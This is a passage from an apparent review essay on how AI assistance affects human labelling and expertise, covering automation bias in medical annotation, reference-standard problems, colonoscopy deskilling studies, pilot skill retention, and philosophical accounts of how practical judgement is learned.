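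Beck and colleagues also found that students in the second group accepted 73% of all suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become more trusting. They often corrected the model when it labelled an irrelevant tweet as a neutral comment. This is reasonable evidence that they kept thinking, but we can't tell how many wrong suggestions they accepted because the new tweets had no expert labels.

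One student in the third group spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. The researchers removed this student's labels, since everyone else had spent at least seven seconds per tweet. A company that does not record labelling times could not easily spot such a worker, whose labels would look unusually consistent with the model.

Even when a company doesn't show workers a suggestion, it can't be sure that their labels are independent. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. Summaries are particularly easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the share may be quite different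 for tasks such as marking X-rays. But a developer who buys labels can't easily tell which ones workers have copied from a model.

Agreement between labellers doesn't prove that a label is right, because people who see the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is correct. In the fracture study, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. Suppose three radiologists see the same false mark and each independently has a 50% chance of accepting it. All three will accept it one time in eight. If they read the image without the mark, and each independently has a 5% chance of making the same mistake, all three will make it one time in 8,000. Unanimous agreement is therefore much weaker evidence when everyone has seen the model's answer.

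### Who decides whether a suggestion was wrong?

Every study of automation bias needs a reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct. A person relies too much on AI if she accepts a wrong suggestion, so if researchers misidentify which suggestions are wrong, they will also misjudge her reliance. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* how much this can change a study's conclusions.

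In one study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student labelled all the images twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. With AI, students first gave their own answer, then saw the software's answer and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it, and could change their answer. The software was deliberately mediocre and agreed with the public labels on 35 of the 50 images.

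Those labels came from a public collection of knee X-rays graded from 0 for a healthy knee to 4 for severe disease. The researchers chose 25 images with grade 0 and 25 with grades 2 to 4. They left out grade 1, which is too doubtful to count as either healthy or diseased.

AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images without seeing the public labels or anyone else's answers, and meet to resolve their disagreements. The panel gave 23 of the 50 images grade 1. On the remaining 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

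| | Public labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Significant in the main analysis? | Yes | No |
| Share of answers that accepted a wrong suggestion | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The panel classed 21 of the 27 images as diseased, so a student who called every knee diseased would have been right 77.8% of the time. The higher accuracy in the second column therefore does not mean that the students were better than they had seemed.

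Most of the original gain came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify. Measured against the public labels, the software's answer led students to correct 116 wrong answers on these images and change 26 right answers to wrong ones. On the other 27 images, they corrected 68 and made 33 wrong. The software had learned from the same collection of labels, so on doubtful images it mostly steered students towards those labels. Whether this improved their answers depends on whether the labels were right.

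Leaving out the doubtful images explains much of the difference between the two columns. On the 27 clear images, the gain was not significant by the public labels either. Baltay and colleagues therefore also scored all 50 images by the panel's grades, counting the doubtful ones first as healthy and then as diseased, and the gain was not significant either way. A small benefit on the clear images is still plausible, since two secondary tests found one.

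The measure of over-reliance changed for a similar reason. For three images, the public label was "healthy" but the panel and the software both found disease. Students had agreed with the software 101 times on these images, and when the researchers switched from the public labels to the panel's, those agreements counted as good judgement instead of mistakes. On two other images, the panel found disease that both the software and the public label had missed, so 51 agreements changed from good judgement to mistakes.

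The kind of error students accepted also depended on how the researchers treated doubtful images. When the researchers excluded these images, every wrong suggestion that students accepted was a missed case of disease. When they counted the images as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms. When they counted them as diseased, all 533 were missed cases. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could be too confident about whether students using the software tend to follow false alarms or overlook disease.

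The panel was not a reliable standard. Before the meeting, agreement among its members was only 0.181 on the five-point scale and 0.381 on the simpler question of whether the knee was diseased. The panel tended to give higher grades than the public collection, which might mean that the collection missed early disease or that the panel was too quick to see it. In the meeting, the panel gave different final grades to some images that had identical sets of individual grades. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the verdict on AI help was unstable, not that the panel was right.

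The students were untrained and worked with weak software, so the figures can't be applied to radiologists. But the scoring problem would affect any study of experts that takes its correct answers from the data used to train the AI. It is less serious in the ChatGPT trials, because the researchers added the errors themselves and knew which recommendations they had altered.

### What does even a correct label leave out?

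Even if the reference standard is right and the reviewer never copies the software, her label records only her conclusion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied managers at a US hospital who were evaluating AI tools for radiology. The tools did well against expert labels but often disappointed in trials at the hospital. The researchers attribute this to the difference between "know-what", the answers that experts can state, and "know-how", how they reach those answers in practice.

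For example, a radiologist unsure about a shadow may compare it with last year's scan, read the patient's history and phone the doctor who ordered the test, then record only the label "benign". A model trained on the image and the label can learn which shadows tend to be benign, but not that this one required a phone call. More labels of the same kind won't supply the information that settled the case if it was never in the image.

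Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed AI developers for *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*. Many of the developers treated domain experts, such as health workers, mainly as people who collected and entered data. When the data were poor, the developers tended to blame these experts and look for ways to control their work more closely. The developers seldom asked the experts what the system should do or whether its categories made sense.

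"Deskilling" in that title refers to how developers treated expertise, and the interviews did not measure whether anyone lost a skill. But treating experts this way affects the labels. Experts can't report that a knee is neither "diseased" nor "healthy" if those are the only choices, and they can't explain that the categories are wrong if nobody consults them. The panel in the study by Baltay and colleagues could report so many doubtful cases because it could use all five grades.

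### When is assisted labelling good enough?

Supporters of assisted labelling can reply that it is faster and that unaided people also make many mistakes. In the first part of the study by Levy and colleagues, the software offered a list of likely concepts only after a clinician had marked a term herself. This cut the median time to label a term from six seconds to three, with no overall loss of accuracy. When the software also marked the terms, it saved less time. Clinicians were about 30% faster when a suggestion was right, but five seconds slower than people working from scratch when its label was wrong.

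The strongest evidence that AI can help professionals comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. There was no sign that the software led radiologists to overlook other cancers. If it had, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening, but the rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it.

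MASAI shows that automation bias need not outweigh the benefits of a good system in a well-designed programme. The bias may still have been present, since a system can lead radiologists to miss some cancers while helping them find more of others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

Assisted labels are therefore often good enough for making decisions or building a large dataset quickly. They are less suitable for finding the model's errors, because the errors that reviewers accept count as correct answers. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. If they are wrong labels like those in the study by Levy and colleagues, clinicians would correct about 83, so the records would give a fairly good picture of the model's performance. If they are cancers the model failed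 to mark, readers like those in the eye-tracking study would find about 39 with the software's help and about 71 without it.

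## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Reviewers can catch a model's mistakes only while they can still judge a case without it. Someone who works with good software every day may stay accurate for years while getting worse on her own, and the decline would not show in her ordinary results. To detect it, researchers have to measure how well she does the task without the software, both before she starts using it and after she has used it for some time.

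The cases must also be equally hard both times. If a hospital's patients are younger in the second period, doctors will probably find less disease however skilled they are. The doctors must also try equally hard both times, since people overlook more when they hurry. Ideally, researchers would test similar doctors who never use the software as well, because performance can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

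Even a fair comparison may not show whether a doctor did worse because she lost skill, made less effort or lost awareness of the situation. One way to tell is to see how fast she recovers. Effort can return within a day, once she knows that no software will help her, but a lost skill should take practice to rebuild.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, and it falls short of this standard in several ways.

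### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which doctors remove because they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer.

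Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. The centres installed it in late 2021 for a trial and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived with 648 from about three months afterwards, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

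The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

Since the patients differed between the two periods, the researchers also calculated an odds ratio adjusted for age, sex and warning signs such as bleeding. The odds are the number of colonoscopies with an adenoma divided by the number without one, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change. The adjusted ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), which corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%, with a plausible range of 17% to 26% for the later rate.

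The trial assigned AI by date, but the comparison between autumn and winter was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired because their schedules were fuller (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

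Withdrawal times would help to test this, but the researchers did not have them. A withdrawal time is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out, and a shorter inspection could lower detection without any loss of skill.

The adjustment for differences between patients was also rough. It split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas than women, while the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it.

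Critics also point out that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, fell significantly. They find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, according to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

The first of these results is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though it just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did stay level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were too rare to rule out a fall or rise of nearly half.

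Luck may explain some of the differences between centres. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. A centre with an unusually good quarter will usually do less well in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. This effect explains the overall fall less well, since nothing suggests that the researchers chose the four centres for their high rates.

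The results from the days with AI are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, a higher rate than on winter days without AI but a lower one than before the software arrived. The doctors may have got worse, and the software may have made up for half of the loss. Or the winter patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier, either of which would have lowered the winter rates both with and without AI.

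Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other causes were unlikely to have changed such experienced doctors much in that time. By the same argument, it would be surprising if using AI on some days had destroyed a fifth of their ability. The researchers' own explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be lower effort rather than lost skill, though patients would still be worse off.

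### Little change at three Norwegian clinics

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the trial. The other seven were still learning, so their results are more relevant to how people acquire the skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so the differing results did not come from rival groups.

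The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of the six found such polyps less often at the end than at the start, and three found them more often.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
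| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI in the later period | On days between those with AI | After the AI had gone altogether |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Adjusted for differences between patients | Yes | No |

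The Norwegian ratio is not adjusted for differences between patients, and their reasons for having a colonoscopy changed. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who came for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, and doctors found polyps in about half of these patients. Even if the detection rate for each reason had stayed the same, the change in reasons would have produced roughly half of the small fall in the overall rate, from 28.3% to 27.2%.

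The experienced doctors may still have lost some skill. If their true rate had fallen by three percentage points, a comparison of this size would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in three. The two studies' confidence intervals also overlap, and a fall from 28.3% to between 23% and 26% would fit both, although the studies counted different things. The difference between the two odds ratios could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 on a simple calculation).

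If the difference is real, the timing may explain it. A Polish doctor might work without the software one day and have it back the next, while a Norwegian doctor in the last phase had to work without it for months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed. The researchers combined all the colonoscopies in the last phase, so they could also have missed a short dip in performance at its start.

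The Norwegian doctors may also have relied less on the software. The experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it, and its sound signal irritated some doctors in the trial. Doctors who largely ignore an aid still get their usual practice, so their results are weak evidence about doctors who depend on one.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after they began using AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates learned faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". Over three years, though, doctors may improve by doing more colonoscopies, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

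There is less evidence from other specialties. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of doctors in any specialty. Of the nine main studies he appraised, only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. He chose studies by judgement and didn't aim to find them all, so others may exist in radiology or pathology. But the large trials of AI in mammography measured what radiologists found with the software, and a good result doesn't rule out a decline in what they could find without it.

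### What do pilots keep, and what do they lose?

Pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The researchers first tested manual control. An autopilot moves the controls, while a flight director only shows the pilot which movements to make. The pilots flew with both, with only the flight director, and with neither. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with everything switched off, yet the group mostly flew well. As they neared the airport, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot, and in 5 of 48 cases in each of the two conditions without it. This difference was not statistically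 significant.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and advances through the steps of the route. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases. These deviations averaged nearly 4,700 feet, compared with under 1,000 feet when the pilots flew by hand along the computer's route. Errors that large probably came from lapses in following the flight plan rather than clumsy handling. Pilots also had trouble recognising faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warning system.

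Casner told Inside Science that the pilot has to build a mental picture of where the aircraft is and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20.0% of the time with the autopilot, 11.7% with only the flight director and 6.9% with neither. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Supervising a system attentively may preserve some skill, but the pattern may also arise because some pilots are more attentive than others.

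Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not show how much skill each pilot had lost. Some of the missing evidence comes from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' manual control survived well if they had learned it thoroughly, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. This shows that disuse can cause such a loss, though pilots who supervise automation don't stop flying completely. Gan and Gan cite research beyond aviation by Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones.

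Manual control skills can deteriorate too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

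The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated from the ideal path. A pilot could stray further from that path without making more serious errors. Long-haul pilots also land less often whether or not they use automation, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of too little practice than of the autopilot.

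Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. An airline that relied on its pilots' opinions of their own skill would have missed the problem.

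*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a similar finding from 2018 by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, without AI, continuously for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is only one group, but it is good evidence of a real loss of skill, because trying harder does not help someone who no longer knows the steps.

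### Lost skill, less effort or lost awareness?

These results have more than one cause. The accountants had forgotten how to do the work. Some of the pilots' navigation errors may also have come from lost skill, but others may have happened because the pilots were thinking about something else and lost track of where the aircraft was. If AI caused the fall in Poland, lower effort or attention seems the most likely explanation, because the fall came so quickly and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss once they no longer had the AI.

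Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI to find polyps. In the other, mammogram readers became worse at detecting cancer when they merely expected help from software. Both changes happened during the task, with no long period of disuse in which a skill could decay. A doctor who searches less thoroughly with AI could keep the habit when working without it, and if the habit lasted for years, it might become a loss of skill.

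Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus more on other parts of the work. For example, a doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall or to judge which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

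The Polish data offer little support for this account. Exposing the bowel wall more carefully should have helped doctors find adenomas on days without AI too, yet they found fewer. Doctors may have become better at judging which growths mattered, but the study did not measure that. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for well-designed trials to establish whether the effect is real.

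A better study could use colonoscopy recordings in which the researchers already know where the polyps are. Doctors would first mark the polyps in one set of recordings without AI. Half the doctors, chosen at random, would then use AI at work for a year while the rest worked without it. All of them would then mark a second, equally difficult set without AI. The doctors who hadn't used AI would show the effect of a year of ordinary work, and changes in patients or workload wouldn't distort the comparison.

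The researchers could separate effort from skill by paying some of the doctors for accuracy in the second test. If payment restored their earlier scores, the problem would be effort. If they still did worse, and improved only after several weeks of practice, they had probably lost some of the skill. The test would cover only part of the work, because a doctor who watches a recording doesn't control the camera. The researchers would also learn little about practical judgement in unusual cases, where experts may disagree about the right answer. The pilots' difficulties with navigation are a reason to worry about such cases, but researchers can score navigation because it has a correct answer.

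### Does a loss matter if the aid is always available?

Even a real loss of skill may not matter much. Few people regret that they can no longer find a square root by hand, and a doctor whose software always works may never need to find a polyp alone. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier technologies mostly did less damage than people feared, and that two large reviews found calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is less relevant to a radiologist, since someone can avoid cognitive impairment and still forget how to do a particular task. The lower risk may also be because healthier people use more technology.

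The argument fails if the aid is sometimes unavailable, as it was at the Polish centres. If using AI caused the fall there, patients later examined without it received a worse colonoscopy than they would have before the centres introduced it. Patients examined with AI may not have been better off either. The adjusted odds ratio for colonoscopies with AI, compared with those done before its introduction, was 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02), so the software did not clearly make up for whatever else had changed.

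Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why better software can leave people less prepared for its failure. In the model, an organisation has software that finds errors and staff who can also find them, but it has to pay to keep the staff in practice. The better the software, the less the staff's skill adds while the software is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

| | Less informative software | More informative software |
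|---|---|---|
| Errors found while the software works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the better software pays for no routine practice. When the software fails, the organisation starts training again, and after ten periods it is only six points behind the other organisation.

These invented figures help show when the loss of skill would be acceptable. Suppose the software is down 5% of the time, and detection stays at its initial low level throughout each failure. The organisation with the better software still finds about 95% of errors, compared with 86% for the other. It falls behind overall only if the software is down more than about 19% of the time. An organisation that cares about average detection could therefore reasonably accept the loss. This would not be reasonable for an organisation that must avoid even one week of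 poor detection, because if 100 errors arrived just after a failure, its staff would miss about 78, compared with 25 at the other organisation.

An aid can also be wrong while it is running. Radiologists know to work without the software when it crashes, but if a new scanner makes it miss a type of cancer, they get no warning and need their own skill to notice. So "always available" has to mean that the software is always right, or at least that something else reliably catches its errors.

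Loss of skill can also make software look better than it is. Across the four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in an average of 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was installed. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. A centre with these rates that started recording results only after installing the AI would have credited the software with a gain of about three points, although its doctors were finding adenomas about three points less often with the software than they had before it was installed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, if the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

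The same problem affects the independent labels that developers use to test a model. If a hospital's radiologists have become worse at finding small cancers on their own, they will overlook more of the cancers that the software also misses. The test will count the software as correct on those cases, even though the radiologists never saw what it had marked.

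## How is practical judgement learned, and does AI assistance prevent it?

The experienced doctors and pilots had learned their work before the automation arrived. A trainee who starts with the software may never learn those skills, a risk called never-skilling. In medicine, she may fail to learn how to decide whether to remove a polyp, as well as how to spot one. Suppose a doctor finds a small polyp in a frail man of 85 who takes blood thinners. Removing it could cause bleeding, and leaving it might never harm him, because such polyps usually take years to become cancer. Software can mark the polyp on the screen, but whether to remove it depends on his other illnesses and what he wants from the years he has left, and no rule settles how to weigh these.

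Philosophers who worry that AI will stop people from learning practical judgement usually start from Aristotle's account of how people learn it.

### Learning from particular cases

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines practical wisdom, the ability to decide well about human affairs, as a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". It is broader than practical judgement in one line of work because it concerns living well in general. But Aristotle accepts that people also show it in a particular matter when they reason well towards a good end that no technical art covers.

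Practical wisdom requires more than general knowledge, because people always act in particular cases. Aristotle gives the example of someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest but not which meats are light. That person will not make anyone healthier, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to. Similarly, a trainee may know that doctors should spare frail patients risky procedures but fail to notice that a particular patient is frail.

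This is why Aristotle thinks that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise. Mathematics is abstract, whereas people learn about particular cases only through experience, which takes time. He compares seeing what to do in a particular case to seeing that a figure is a triangle. He also advises listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say, because "experience has given them an eye". Labels leave out much of what people learn through this kind of experience.

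Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, the ability to decide what to do, from understanding, which is only the ability to judge someone else's view of what to do. A doctor who reviews a treatment plan written by software is using understanding, which Aristotle says is neither having practical wisdom nor acquiring it. If he is right, a trainee will not learn to decide by approving the software's decisions. But he also observes that the same people tend to have both abilities, so reviewing may still help.

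A good result does not prove good deliberation. Aristotle does not count reaching the right conclusion from a false premise as deliberating well. A trainee who accepts a correct recommendation without knowing why it is correct is in a similar position, and the good outcome gives her no reason to work differently next time.

Aristotle says that practical wisdom cannot be forgotten, which contradicts the people who now cite him. He says pleasure and pain can ruin it by making someone lose sight of the right aim, but he does not mention disuse. His account supports the worry that trainees won't develop judgement better than the worry that experts will lose it. He gives almost no argument that practical wisdom can't be forgotten, and he may be wrong. But the accountants who forgot how to do their routine tasks are not evidence against him, because they had lost technical knowledge, which he thought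 people could forget.

### From following rules to seeing what to do

Aristotle says that experience gives people an eye for particular cases, but does not explain how. Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, proposed an explanation in the 1980s. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) summarises it with examples from driving and chess.

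| Stage | How the learner decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognise | Changes to second gear when the speedometer shows 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues learned from examples | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses what to pay attention to | Attends to speed on a motorway exit and works out whether to brake |
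| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides how to slow down |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Brakes with the right pressure without comparing options |

The hardest step comes at the competent stage. By then the learner recognises more relevant features than she can handle, and no teacher can list every situation in advance. She has to choose what to treat as important without knowing whether she is right. If she chooses badly, she feels responsible, whereas a novice can blame the rules she was given.

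Dreyfus argues that a learner will keep improving only if she takes responsibility for her choices and replays her successes and failures in her mind. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who avoided emotional involvement stopped developing and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules.

Dreyfus does not discuss AI assistance, but his account implies that a trainee whose software chooses the plan could handle thousands of cases without ever making the kind of choice that would take her past competence. If the plan fails, she can blame the software, just as the novice blames the rules.

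The evidence for the model is thin. Dreyfus relies mostly on descriptions of what skilled performance feels like. In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that an expert can play well with little conscious calculation. But the experiment tested only one player, and chess is unusual in having fixed rules and a clear winner.

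*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds a stage of mastery for highly motivated people and defends the claim that when things go normally, experts make no decisions and just do what usually works. Aristotle would disagree, at least about practical matters. He says that people should deliberate slowly and then act quickly, and he distinguishes good deliberation from quick guesswork.

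The disagreement is smaller in unfamiliar situations, where Dreyfus accepts that even an expert has to reason from rules and facts. Software is also most likely to make mistakes in these situations. A doctor who takes over from it therefore needs a trained eye to notice that the case is unusual, and practice in reasoning to decide what to do.

### When does experience teach anything?

Some people judge badly after decades of experience, which neither Aristotle's account nor the Dreyfus model explains well. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer an explanation. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied the errors that intuition produces. They expected to disagree, but found that they agreed on when to trust an intuitive judgement:

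1. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues.
2. The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through practice and good feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. The researchers asked them about specific incidents, identified the cues they relied on, and used those cues to train new nurses. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. With enough effort, some knowledge that seems impossible to put into words can be written down.

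Stock trading doesn't meet the first condition. If traders could predict a share's price from public information, the price would already reflect that information. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Practice would not have helped the experts, because the events were too complex to predict.

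People learn little from merely being in the loop if they don't find out how their decisions turned out. A radiologist who confirms 5,000 marks but never hears what happened to the patients gets plenty of practice with hardly any feedback. The outcomes she never hears about are often the same ones that developers lack as labels. For example, when a loan officer refuses an applicant, neither she nor a model can learn whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

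Software can also reduce the amount of useful practice. Suppose a trainee reads 4,000 mammograms, of which 20 show cancer. If the software marks 17 of the 20 cancers before she looks, she can practise finding a cancer unaided on only three.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and confirmed his own predictions. Similarly, if an intensive-care doctor moves a patient to palliative care because of a false prediction of death, and the patient then dies, both the doctor and a model retrained on the record could wrongly learn that the prediction was correct.

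People can't reliably tell by introspection whether they have learned a real skill, because false intuitions can feel as convincing as sound ones. Skill also varies between tasks within the same job. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such variation is normal among professionals. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who is good at finding polyps is also good at deciding which patients should have them removed.

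### Would AI take away the practice?

In *AI and Phronesis*, Eisikovits and Feldman (2022) use Aristotle's account of *phronesis* (Greek for practical wisdom) to argue that AI threatens practical judgement.

1. People develop practical wisdom by making practical judgements again and again.
2. AI is taking over many ordinary judgements, such as who deserves credit or where to send police officers.
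3. People therefore get less practice.
4. Eventually they become less able to make such judgements at all.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) compares moral skills with the craft skills of machinists, which lost their value when factories automated. She discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. If a robot looks after an elderly woman, for instance, her son may lose chances to learn patience and attention to another person's needs. Vallor considers such skills necessary for practical wisdom but not identical to it. She thinks technology could also strengthen moral skills, but doubts that markets and culture currently push it in that direction.

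The first step of the argument holds only under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If people learn from practice only when they get good feedback, AI does little harm by taking over judgements they weren't learning from. A loan officer who never found out how her refusals turned out has less learning to lose than a nurse who sees within a day whether a baby was ill.

The claim that making fewer judgements at work leads to a general loss of moral competence is also doubtful. A loan officer who no longer assesses applicants still settles quarrels between colleagues and decides how to bring up her children. If skill is as uneven as Kahneman and Klein believe, these decisions may do little to preserve her judgement about loans, but losing that judgement may also do little damage to the rest of her life. The argument is therefore more convincing about judgement in a particular line of work than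 about moral competence in general.

Aristotle considers the objection that people do not need practical wisdom if they can follow good advice, just as people who want to be healthy obey a doctor and do not study medicine. He replies that a person is good only if she chooses the right act herself and for its own sake. This is a reason to care about people's judgement even if machines decide better, but it will not persuade a patient who only wants the right treatment.

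### Does losing a technical skill mean losing judgement?

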